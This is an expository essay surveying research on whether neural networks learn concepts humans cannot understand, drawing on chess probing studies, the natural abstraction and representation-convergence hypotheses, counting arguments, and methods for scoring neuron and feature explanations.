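One puzzle illustrates what there was to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, then retreated it to e3 after Black drove it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The pawn push weakens the protection around Black's king, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be. A few moves later, White can give up the queen (9 points by the usual count) for a knight and a bishop (6 points) and still stand better. If the pawn had stayed on h7, White would be losing after this trade.

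In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn advance right in front of White's own king. It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, but say this description may be incomplete. They also compared the concept's vector with vectors for named concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles before studying it and 2 of 4 afterward, and called one of its ideas useful but "not natural".

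The grandmaster apparently learned something that nobody could name properly, much as people learn to recognise dogs. It is less clear whether this counts as interpreting the concept. Getting half the puzzles right is not reliable prediction, and finding AlphaZero's move is a different task from saying when the concept applies. To test whether the grandmaster could do the latter, the researchers would have had to include similar-looking positions where the concept doesn't apply. A player who always chose the quiet preparatory move might do well on the puzzles and badly on those positions.

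The concepts' influence on AlphaZero's moves is also uncertain. Schut's (2025) doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, which includes the chess work, separates locating a concept, verifying that it influences the model's behaviour, and translating it for humans. The vectors distinguish continuations that AlphaZero preferred from ones it rejected, but the tests with student networks and puzzles did not change a vector inside AlphaZero to see whether its moves changed.

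### When probes stop finding human concepts

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million weights and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without search. They concluded that its deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". This is more worrying than a few unfamiliar concepts in a network that mostly relies on familiar ones, which may be the case in AlphaZero.

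Researchers took 1,500 chess positions that experts had labelled with strategic concepts, and chose six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a knight is hard to dislodge). They trained probes to detect each concept in layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The probes were right 70–85% of the time in layers 2 and 5, but only 50–65% of the time in layer 15. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

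They also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these. For knight outposts, one type of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Lomasov and colleagues describe the overall drop as 10–20%, but in their results it ranges from about 1 to 12 percentage points. They take the drop as evidence that the network memorises patterns instead of understanding principles. That may be true, since the network plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, but a memorised pattern isn't a concept alien to people.

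The decline across layers is more relevant, and it has at least three possible explanations. The deeper layers may have replaced human concepts with ones that people can't understand. They may contain the same concepts in a form the probes can't detect. Or they may have dropped concepts that only the earlier layers used.

A probe can easily miss a concept whose form changes between layers. Suppose an early layer records whether White or Black controls the centre, as +1 or −1. A later layer records whether the *player to move* controls it and whose turn it is, both also as +1 or −1. Multiplying the two later numbers recovers the original one. But if all four combinations are equally common, no linear probe for "White controls the centre" can be right more than 75% of the time. For a similar reason, probes for piece colour did badly on the Othello network described earlier.

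Lomasov's linear probes also read activations only at the token for the chosen move, although the network keeps separate activations for 79 tokens. A third type of probe, a small neural network, read all 79. It could in principle have matched a linear probe by ignoring the other tokens, but it scored at least 11 points lower than both linear methods on every concept in ordinary chess. A low score can therefore mean that a probe was trained badly, even when the activations contain the information.

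AlphaZero is a useful comparison, although its network has a different design. In an earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) probed the network for more than a hundred human concepts at every layer and at many stages of training. For many concepts, the probes' accuracy rose quickly over roughly the first ten layers, then levelled off or declined. They inferred that the network finishes computing these concepts early, and that later layers either select a move or compute something they hadn't probed for.

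They also explain that later layers can't add information about the position, because they receive only what earlier layers pass on. Later layers can, however, make existing information easier or harder for a linear probe to read. If a probe's score falls with depth, the information may therefore be gone or only rearranged.

One of their examples looks like a concept that AlphaZero computes early and then makes little use of. Probes could read "imbalance", a measure of each side's mix of pieces, from the network's early layers but not from the end of its main body. Imbalance also received almost no weight when McGrath and colleagues modelled AlphaZero's evaluation of positions as a weighted combination of human concepts.

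In another case, AlphaZero's concept of who is winning differed from a human-made one in a way that any chess player can understand. McGrath and colleagues trained a probe on AlphaZero's network to predict the overall score that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, gives a position. Among the positions with the largest errors, there were 12 where the probe favoured White much more than Stockfish did, and in all of them Black's queen was about to be captured as part of an exchange. Stockfish's scoring formula can ignore this because its search plays exchanges out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network probably has to anticipate the capture.

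None of this proves that people can interpret the later layers. When McGrath and colleagues used an automatic method to split AlphaZero's activations into parts, they could interpret some of them, but most of those from later layers remained unexplained. A failed probe for a human concept doesn't show what the network uses instead. To argue for an alien concept, researchers would have to find a specific direction in the later layers, show that changing it changes the network's moves, and then seriously try to teach the concept to people.

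### Conversations and new words

Showing people solved puzzles is a slow way to teach a concept, and it probably works best for those who are already close to understanding it. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters for this reason. They also suggested letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, whose replies would help them work out why their first idea was wrong.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea further and proposes that language models do the teaching. In this approach, called agentic interpretability, a model holds a long conversation with a person to help them understand the model itself, while keeping track of what they know and find confusing. In the paper's imaginary example, a talking version of AlphaZero notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex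 positional play. It introduces a concept under the made-up name "super_chess_37" and sets puzzles at the right level.

The made-up name is part of a separate proposal, which Kim and colleagues attribute to John Hewitt and others, to add a new word to a language model's vocabulary for a concept that no human word fits. Their example is a word for the model's notion of a "good" answer. If that notion differs slightly from ours, the word "good" hides the difference, because people and the model use it for different concepts. Schut and colleagues similarly argue that any description of a new chess concept in existing words will make it sound like the old ones.

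Suppose a model favours answers that are correct and admit some uncertainty, and someone gives the model the word "goodish" for this preference. A person could then ask for a goodish answer to a question, compare it with a merely good one, and ask for an answer that just misses being goodish. Each request produces an example that the person would otherwise have to find by searching thousands of answers.

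The word is a convenient label, but anything can be given a label, including the 3,072 patternless pluses and minuses in the earlier example. The word helps people understand only if they eventually learn to use it correctly themselves. The model's explanation of the word could also be wrong, even if the model always uses the word correctly.

In a fair test, therefore, the person would predict whether the concept applies to new cases, including near misses, after the conversation has ended and without access to the model. The test would need far more than four cases, because someone guessing between yes and no has a 31% chance of getting at least 3 out of 4 right, but only about a 0.1% chance of getting at least 30 out of 40 right. It would also need a second group that studied the same examples without the conversation, to show whether the conversation helped.

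Kim and colleagues expect evaluation to be difficult. The person's replies are part of the method, so each conversation differs, and a result with one person may not apply to another. Language models could stand in for people in some trials, but only to a limited extent. If the concept goes beyond human knowledge, the person can't easily check whether the lesson was true. Kim and colleagues also concede that the approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, so they consider directly inspecting a model's internals better for high-stakes safety work.

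### Noticing that a concept is missing

A teacher first needs to know that people are missing a concept. Chess players get a hint of this when a program beats them with moves they can't explain, but in other fields a list of human concepts can look complete when it isn't. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect a missing concept from contradictions among the concepts people already have.

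In one thought experiment, a traveller believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance from the North Pole and distance from the South Pole. On the surface of a globe with a radius of 1, the two distances always add up to π, so moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But if the traveller dives to a depth of 0.2, the distances at that depth add up to only 0.8π. Halfway between the poles, each falls from about 1.57 to 1.26. The traveller expects one distance to rise when the other falls, and can't explain why both fell without the concept of depth.

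Parisini and colleagues look for the same kind of contradiction inside networks. They take two human concepts, $a$ and $b$, and a direction $c$ that a sparse autoencoder has found without human labels. They measure the similarity $s$ of each pair on a scale from −1 to 1. The three are "frustrated", a term from physics, if

$$\operatorname{sign}(s_{ab}) \ne \operatorname{sign}(s_{ac}\,s_{bc})$$

If $a$ and $b$ both oppose $c$, then $s_{ac}$ and $s_{bc}$ are negative and their product is positive, which suggests that $a$ and $b$ should go together. If $a$ and $b$ oppose each other instead, as the two distances do, there is a contradiction whose strength is the size of the product. For example, similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 give a strength of 0.3. The overall score is the strength of the strongest contradiction for each pair of human concepts, averaged over all pairs.

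The result depends on how one measures similarity. Comparing the directions of two arrows in activation space treats all differences as equally important, even those that don't affect the network's answer. Parisini and colleagues give more weight to differences that change the prediction, especially where the prediction is uncertain. The weight includes the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "yes", which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95 or 0.05.

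Parisini and colleagues tested the method on a simulated treasure hunt, in which a model has to determine whether a treasure lies within a certain distance. The model receives a signal encoding the treasure's position, but the only human concepts available are the two polar distances. In 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat one, the weighted score was significantly higher for the round Earth (p = 0.005). The unweighted score didn't clearly distinguish the two (p = 0.12). They also report detecting frustration in real language and vision tasks, where adding the missing concept changed how the known concepts related to one another.

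A high score is a reason to look for a missing concept, but it doesn't identify the concept or show that people could understand it. The score can also be high when no concept is missing. For example, any two of the shares of a budget that go to rent, food and savings tend to move in opposite directions, because more of one leaves less for the others. These shares would count as frustrated, though all are easy to understand.

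The method can also miss a gap. In the flat version of the treasure hunt, depth affected whether the treasure was close enough, so a person without that concept would have made mistakes. But depth was unrelated to either polar distance in that version, and the two known concepts never contradicted each other.

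## Arguments over whether untranslatable concepts must exist

Failing to teach people a concept never proves that nobody could learn it, so some researchers have argued from general principles instead. There are several arguments that capable networks will mostly use concepts people can grasp, and others that networks have plenty of room for concepts people can't. Any of these arguments, if sound, would apply even to networks that nobody has examined.

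### Does the world supply the concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, summarise it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. As an argument that people can understand networks, it has three premises:

1. For most systems, a short summary contains nearly everything that helps to predict what happens elsewhere or later.
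2. Good learners find these summaries because they are so useful.
3. Human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind.

One of Wentworth's examples is a gas. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, and recording the position and velocity of each would take six times as many numbers. But the molecules collide so often that small errors in the record soon make it useless for prediction. A few numbers, such as the energy and the volume, remain useful. This follows from how gases behave, so it should hold for any observer.

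In one mathematical version, a "natural latent" is a variable that meets two conditions, at least approximately. Once you know its value, knowing one part of the system doesn't help you predict the others, and you can work out its value from any one part. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and does so 1,000 times. If you already know that bias, the first 500 tosses don't help you predict the last 500. You can also estimate the bias from either half, typically to within about 2 percentage points. So the bias is a natural latent. The result of the third toss isn't, because you can't work it out from the second half of the tosses. Wentworth's theorem is, roughly, that learners with different models of the same data can translate natural latents into each other's terms.

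A natural latent can still be unreadable. One example is the list of 3,072 patternless pluses and minuses hidden in the invented pictures. Suppose 2,000 pictures of one class are split into two halves. Once you know the list, one half gives you no further information about the other, and averaging either half recovers all but two or three of the signs. The list therefore meets both conditions for a natural latent, and a good learner would find it, but a person could only read it out sign by sign. Since the first two premises can be true while the conclusion is false, the argument depends on the third.

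The third premise is doubtful. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can), points out that our concepts reflect our needs and the structure of our brains as well as the world. There may be many useful ways to divide up reality, and humans have adopted only some of them. The history of entropy shows that the human stock of concepts is incomplete and that people can add to it. Nobody had the concept until the nineteenth century, although gases had entropy all along, and physics students now learn it in a few weeks.

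A defender of the hypothesis can argue that the invisible patterns in photographs are bad abstractions that work only because the collections of photographs are narrow, so better networks with broader training should not rely on them. Li and colleagues found that these patterns are much less useful for training without labels, which gives this reply some support. But the reply depends on a prediction about future networks that the hypothesis doesn't guarantee.

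### What agreement between models shows

If networks get their concepts from the world, separately trained networks should end up with similar ones. Pierucci and colleagues describe the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues as the claim that, as models become more capable, they tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data.

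Researchers can test this by comparing which inputs each model represents as similar. They can't compare activations neuron by neuron, because the twelfth neuron in one model has no particular relation to the twelfth neuron in another. Suppose two models process the same 100 photographs, and for each photograph we list the ten others that each model places closest to it. Unrelated models would share about one of these neighbours per photograph by chance. If the two models share seven, they represent similarities among the photographs in much the same way.

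Two models can place the same concepts near each other and still differ in their overall layout. Both might put dogs next to wolves and cars next to lorries, while one puts dogs closer to cars than to trees and the other does the opposite. According to Pierucci and colleagues, when Gröger, Wen and Brbić adjusted similarity scores for model size, the evidence for global convergence became much weaker, but the similarity between neighbours remained. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, that models share neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

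Even perfect agreement between two models wouldn't show that people can interpret either of them. Two networks trained separately on the pictures with the hidden pluses and minuses could both learn the pattern and sort every picture the same way, even though people can't see the pattern. Real networks seem to share invisible patterns too, since the alterations that Ilyas and colleagues designed to fool one network often fooled others. Pierucci and colleagues therefore treat whether models share a representation as a separate question from whether humans can interpret it. A feature can also be unique to one model and still be easy to interpret, such as a feature for the product codes of the only company whose emails the model has seen.

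Similarity scores don't show which concepts the models use, either. Suppose one model places animals on a map according to their size and speed, and another has the same map turned by 45 degrees. The distances between animals are identical, so each animal has the same neighbours in both models. But the later layers of the first model might use size, while those of the second use size plus speed. With hundreds of dimensions instead of two, such a mixture could be as hard to understand as the bank's sum of 200 facts.

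The argument applies to people only if we also assume that the human brain converges on the same representation. Pierucci and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis, that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match human brain responses. If it is true, people might learn to recognise many shared features by sight or sound. But a match with brain activity doesn't guarantee that a person can predict when the feature is active, because the brain can respond to differences the person never notices.

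A more modest explanation for the agreement is that different models learn from much the same material, such as photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence about the structure of reality, but it might be stronger evidence about whether people can understand the models, because material made by people should be full of human concepts.

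### Learning from human writing

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote using human concepts. Someone who writes about a divorce is thinking about love, money and blame, so a model that tracks those concepts will predict the next sentence better. Later training, in which people rate the model's answers, also favors human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that both kinds of training should create a large overlap between the model's concepts and human ones.

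This is probably the best general reason to expect readable features in language models, but it doesn't cover every feature, because text contains regularities that its writers never noticed. One writer may use "however" twice per thousand words and another three times. A single habit hardly helps to identify a writer, but 200 of them together could do so very well. The model might then have a feature for a weighted sum of 200 habits, which no writer ever thought about. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a similar feature, a "syntactic braid" that jointly tracks clause depth, position in the text, punctuation and length.

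Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, give another reason for doubt. They argue that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate with each other, and that training doesn't put networks under this constraint. The argument applies fully to a network that only sorts photographs. A language model must produce text that people understand, but this constrains its output, not the variables it computes to produce it.

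Even the output may not stay readable if the training goal changes. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study by Lee, Cho and Kiela of artificial agents that could already communicate in human language. When the researchers trained the agents further and rewarded only success at a task that didn't involve language, the agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language but remained useful to them. The drift was in the messages, so the study doesn't show that the agents developed untranslatable concepts.

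Many networks don't learn from human language, and the concepts found in them so far aren't especially alien. Pierucci and colleagues mention TweetyBERT, which learned from recordings of canaries without human labels and still found notes, syllables and phrases. Another network arranged molecules in a map of odours that matched human judgements of which smells are alike, and the same map predicted responses in distantly related animals. Both results fit the natural abstraction hypothesis quite well. But researchers naturally report the structure they recognise, so these successes don't show what else the networks learned.

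### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism that would settle the matter if it were true. Under this principle, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as the intelligence contains "implicit explanatory knowledge" and belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". Under the weak version, humans can understand most of it. Both versions allow people plenty of time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools.

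Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and say they offer no arguments for its truth. They leave the complexity class undefined and call for others to define and prove the principle. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without at least the weak version, which is a reason to want the principle to be true but not to believe it.

The principle draws heavily on the work of the physicist David Deutsch, whose 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* defends a similar optimism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the idea by analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, which is why a phone can run games written for an old console. Explanation may work the same way. If there is a threshold beyond which a mind can understand any explanation, and humans are past it, then an AI could be faster than us or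 remember more, but it couldn't have an explanation that we could never understand.

The analogy has a gap, because simulating a network isn't the same as understanding it. Suppose a small language model needs a billion multiplications to produce a word. A person doing one every ten seconds with pencil and paper would get the same word after more than 300 years, but would have no idea why the model produced it. Humans are universal in the computational sense, but to understand a network they also need an explanation much shorter than the computation. The analogy doesn't guarantee that such an explanation exists, and the 3,072 signs don't have one.

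A defender could reply that a patternless list isn't "explanatory knowledge", so the principle doesn't apply to it. That seems reasonable, but it makes the principle less useful, because a network can still rely on the list and we would need to predict what the network will do. The undefined complexity class carries a similar risk. If we define it as whatever humans can understand, the principle becomes true by definition.

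The weak version is more plausible, but it wouldn't establish that people can understand *every* influential concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by the share of variance explained. Suppose the readable features of a bank's network explain 95% of the variance in its decisions, but the unreadable ones include the concept that determines which large payments skip a security check. The weak version is true of this network, but the bank still can't predict the decisions it probably cares about most.

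### Counting the possible concepts

On the other side, Pierucci and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that there are more possible concepts than descriptions. It goes as follows:

1. At any point in its computation, a network is in some internal state, which is a list of activations. Call the set of all possible states $\mathcal{Z}$.
2. A property divides the states into those that have it and those that don't. We can therefore identify each property with a set of states, such as all the states in which a refusal feature is above some threshold.
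3. The collection of all properties is then the collection of all subsets of $\mathcal{Z}$, written $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$.
4. A description is a finite string of symbols. We can arrange all possible descriptions in one endless list by starting with the shortest, so there are only as many descriptions as there are whole numbers.
5. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite, $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$ is too large to fit in such a list. This follows from a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor.
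6. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

Cantor's method for the fifth step is easy to see on a small scale. Suppose three descriptions apply to three states like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Description B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Description C | no | no | **no** |

Reversing each bold entry down the diagonal (yes, yes, no) gives a property (no, no, yes) that differs from A on state 1, B on state 2 and C on state 3. The same method works on an endless list, so every list of descriptions leaves out some property.

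The mathematics is correct, but it concerns *possible* properties. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that most of these are arbitrary divisions that no network tracks or uses, and that only experiments can show whether trained networks use any that people can't describe. The same argument also applies to a thermometer. If we treat temperature as a continuous quantity, a thermometer has infinitely many possible readings, so those readings have properties that no one could ever describe, yet nobody would conclude that thermometers contain untranslatable concepts.

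No property that a real network uses can be indescribable, because a trained network is a finite file. For example, a direction in a layer of 4,096 neurons, stored with 16 bits per number, takes 65,536 bits, or about three pages of text. Those pages would be unreadable, but they are a finite description. The interesting question is how long the shortest useful description is, and the infinite version of the argument doesn't settle that.

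Pierucci and colleagues recognise that physical networks have finitely many states, so the argument becomes one about how long a description must be. With $N$ states there are $2^N$ properties. A layer of 20 on-or-off neurons has $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) states, and therefore about 10<sup>315,653</sup> properties. There are only 10<sup>6,000</sup> possible texts of 3,000 characters in an alphabet of 100, so almost none of the properties can be described on a page of that length. These properties are the arbitrary tables over 20 parts discussed earlier, and the network would have as much trouble learning most of them as a person would.

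The properties that a network can easily use are a tiny fraction of the total. A neuron in the next layer that switches on when a weighted sum of the 20 values exceeds some threshold can pick out fewer than 10<sup>121</sup> different properties, whatever its weights. About 400 bits are enough to specify any one of them. Later layers can build more complicated properties, but the network's weights still have to produce each one. The counting argument shows that some conceivable properties have no short description, but it gives no reason to think that those are the properties training finds.

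### Halfway between love and a theorem

Pierucci and colleagues also try to imagine what an untranslatable concept might be like. Several of their thought experiments combine subjects that people normally keep apart. In one, a model represents love by the activation $u$ and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof, by the activation $w$. We can then start at love and travel a fraction $t$ of the way to the theorem:

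$$p(t)=u+t\,(w-u)$$

When $t$ is ½, the formula gives the point halfway between them. People have words for what lies between love and hate, such as ambivalence, but no word for this point.

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint's existence alone means nothing, because a midpoint exists between any two activations. If love and the theorem are separate directions, the midpoint contains both at half strength, much as the invented two-neuron layer could contain French and computer code. Later layers might respond specially to the combination. For example, a few neurons could compute the smaller of the two strengths, which is zero at both ends and ½ in the middle. But that would be a feature for text about both love and the theorem, a combination that is rare but easy to understand.

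The midpoint would be more mysterious if it had effects that nobody could predict from its two ingredients. Pierucci and colleagues imagine that a model steered along the path would begin to describe relationships in terms of consistency and limitation and refer to itself more often. These are fairly obvious themes for a mixture of love and Gödel, so even the imagined effects seem to have an ordinary explanation. Researchers would also have to show that the midpoint occurs on normal inputs, since the model may never enter that state without steering.

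In another example, a model represents a particular cadence by Bach as closer to a proof strategy than to another passage of music. This would be surprising, but science has often united things that seemed unrelated. Before Newton, few people would have grouped a falling apple with the Moon, but schoolchildren now learn the concept that connects them, gravity. A strange grouping may therefore reflect a concept that people haven't learned yet. It may also reflect a polysemantic unit, especially if the grouped items are as miscellaneous as those that Pierucci and colleagues list for a model that handles several kinds of data, which include a look of surprise, the indentation of some source code and a symmetry of a torus.

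A more abstract example is an "equivalence class", a group of internal states that a model treats as interchangeable although nobody can find what they have in common. Menon and colleagues studied an artificial arithmetic language that contains a simple case. The unfinished sequences "plus 3" and "negate" look different, but each needs exactly one more expression, so a network could treat them as interchangeable when predicting what comes next. Someone who looked only at the symbols so far, and not at what can follow, might miss this connection.

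These thought experiments show that we can conceive of a stable, influential feature that nobody understands. But people might still come to understand such a feature, because a concept they could learn could produce all the same evidence.

### There is more than one way to predict

A less exotic argument starts from what training rewards. Freiesleben (2023) explains in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that a network trained to classify pictures learns to estimate the probability of each label for a given picture. Training gives it no extra reward for doing this the way people do. To tell sweaters from shoes, it could use their overall shape, cues that people also use (such as shoelaces), a fabric texture that people ignore, or incidental features of the dataset, such as the background.

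Freiesleben thinks networks use all of these. Engineers often reuse parts of a trained network for a new task with excellent results, and this would be unlikely to work so well if the network had learned only chance patterns in its original training data. Some of the concepts that networks learn are ones people use too. In a method called TCAV, researchers find the direction that separates activations for pictures with some concept from activations for pictures without it, then test whether moving along that direction changes the network's answer. They found, for example, that one network relied on red to recognise fire engines. Adversarial examples are Freiesleben's main evidence that networks also learn concepts people don't use.

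This undermines a popular argument for optimism, which is that a network can do what humans do only by using human concepts. However, Freiesleben's "non-human" concepts needn't be untranslatable. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so a fabric texture that nobody has noticed is non-human until somebody points it out. He leaves open whether people could understand the non-human concepts in principle. Freiesleben and König are more pessimistic and question whether people ever will.

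Freiesleben also speculates that there are many more useful concepts that humans don't use than ones they do. In a sense this must be right, since "birds, except ostriches" predicts nearly everything that "birds" does, and so do countless other slight variations that nobody bothers to use. But these variations are all easy to understand, so the number of useful concepts doesn't settle the question that matters here, which is whether training favours concepts that are hard for people to understand.

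Pierucci and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts because they look for them. They compare this pattern to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large universe. TCAV, for example, needs pictures that illustrate a concept, and nobody can supply those for a concept nobody has. Suppose a network has 1,000 influential concepts, half of them familiar, and researchers test for 50 familiar ones and find 45. They would have a 90% success rate but would have learned nothing about the unfamiliar half. Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this problem because they don't start from human labels.

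### Clearer at first, then stranger?

The arguments so far treat all networks alike, but the answer might depend on how capable a network is. In 2019, Chris Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, described a curve that Olah used to sketch how interpretability might change as models improve. (Hubinger stressed that the post was his own interpretation of what Olah believed.)

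The simplest models, such as a weighted sum of a few inputs, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones. As models improve further, their concepts become crisper and more like ours. As evidence, Olah noted that better image networks tended to be more interpretable. InceptionV1, for instance, was more interpretable than the older AlexNet. Beyond roughly human-level performance, he expected concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, making models harder to interpret again.

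The last part of the curve, where interpretability falls, was a guess about systems that didn't exist yet. Hubinger doubted it because the fall might only reflect the limits of an unaided human. If an AI assisted the person, interpretability might keep rising or level off. This counts as human understanding, and the concept as translatable, if the assistant finds explanations that let the person predict new cases alone, but if the person has to keep asking it for the answer, only the assistant can interpret the concept.

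The curve may also vary in shape between concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that the final fall is unlikely for concepts of everyday objects, since there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. The fall is much more likely in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their concepts with better ones. Our concept of matter differs from that of the ancient Greeks, though our concept of a dog is much the same. The essay also predicts new concepts in specialised activities, as when the invention of chess gave people the concept of a pawn.

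The claim about dogs is weaker than it looks. People decide which animals count as dogs, but a network can recognise them by cues that people never use, as the invisible patterns in photographs show. The claim about physics is stronger, but the essay's example of a modern physicist explaining electronics to people in the year 500 suggests that the new concepts would be difficult rather than untranslatable. Those people would struggle to learn electronics in an afternoon, but there is no reason to think that their children couldn't have learned it with good schooling.

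Later work on superposition complicates the early part of the curve, because a weak model's neurons may look confused even when its concepts are clear. Older evidence that concepts become clearer is also shaky. In 2017, Bau and colleagues found that larger image networks had more neurons or groups of neurons that matched human concepts. But Freiesleben points out that they counted a match when the area that activated a unit and the area people had marked overlapped by as little as 4% of their combined size.

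According to Pierucci and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that language models arrange emotions in hierarchies, and that larger models have more complex ones. This could mean that larger models represent human emotions more accurately or that they are starting to make distinctions people don't, and we can't tell which from the complexity of the hierarchies alone.

Chess provides the best evidence about concepts in systems that exceed human ability. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but researchers found many human concepts in it, and grandmasters seem to have learned something from a few of its unfamiliar ones. However, most of the components that McGrath and colleagues extracted from its later layers remained unexplained. So a superhuman system's concepts don't all become alien at once, but they could still drift gradually away from human ones.

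Recent work in mathematics also suggests that AI systems can express some very advanced results in terms that mathematicians can examine. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture related to a problem posed by Paul Erdős, and outside mathematicians checked and analysed its argument. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, called it "apparently settled" while its formal evaluation continues. But a computer can verify a proof that nobody understands, and even a readable proof doesn't show which concepts the system used to find it.

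None of these observations traces the curve itself. To trace it, researchers would have to take a series of increasingly capable models, choose influential features from each at random, and measure how long people need to learn to predict them. If Olah was right, the time would fall until the models reached about human level and then rise. Even a steep rise wouldn't immediately show that some concepts are impossible to learn, because after a month researchers couldn't distinguish a concept that takes a year to learn from one that nobody can ever learn.

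## How many features in real models resist explanation

We can't work out from general arguments what share of a real model's influential concepts people are unable to understand. Researchers have been scoring explanations of neurons and features in bulk since 2023, with very different results. One team found a good explanation for about one neuron in 300, while another scored the typical feature in its learned dictionary close to the maximum. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers tried to explain and how they scored it, and neither figure measures the share of concepts that people can't understand.

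### Scoring an explanation

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. GPT-4 first read passages marked with a neuron's activation on each word and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. Then, given only the explanation and some text, it predicted the activation on each word. Each explanation's score measures how well the predicted activations correlate with the real ones.

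Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 10 and 2 on the words "flew", "to", "Toronto" and "Boston". Given the explanation "names of cities", GPT-4 might predict 0, 0, 10 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.73 with the real values. Given "Canadian cities", it might predict 0, 0, 10 and 0, which raises the correlation to 0.98.

GPT-4 wrote explanations for the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only about 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. A neuron with a low score may still be interpretable. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which a short explanation can't cover, and GPT-4 may have missed a pattern that a person would see.

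High scores can mislead too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites the OpenAI researchers' own warning that the test can't distinguish what a neuron tracks from something that merely correlates with it. If the invented neuron responded to the style of Canadian newspapers, the explanation "Canadian cities" might score well on news articles and fail on novels.

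Predicting a number for every word takes a lot of computation, so researchers now often use two tests that need less, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In "detection", a language model is given the explanation and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it is given passages with certain words marked and judges whether those words activate the feature. Both tests measure only whether the feature is active, not how strongly. If the inactive passages come from random text, even an explanation as broad as "names of cities" could do well, because few random passages mention a city. Including inactive passages that mention other cities, such as Boston, would make the test much harder.

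### Asking people instead

Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the interpretability of neurons and sparse-autoencoder features from the same layer of their small language model, without knowing which were which. The rater gave points for criteria such as confidence in an interpretation and how consistently it fitted the examples. Out of 14 points, the median rating was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. Because the network was the same, the neurons' low ratings reflected a poor choice of units to interpret.

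Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested how well people could interpret 767 units from nine image networks. Participants saw nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images also activates it strongly, as described in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023). They found none of the newer networks easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). This counts against Olah's observation that image networks become more readable as they improve, at least for single neurons.

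The game mostly tests whether people recognise a feature's strongest examples, which is the easiest of the four standards for understanding a concept. Klindt and colleagues replaced the human players with a program that measures how similar images look. Its accuracy fell when they used images that activated the neuron less strongly. A neuron that seems easy to interpret from the nine images that activate it most may therefore be much harder to interpret over the rest of its range.

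### What the dictionary leaves out

Even if every entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary had a good label, some of the network would remain unexplained. Part of what the dictionary misses shows up as reconstruction error, the difference between the original activations and the autoencoder's approximation of them.

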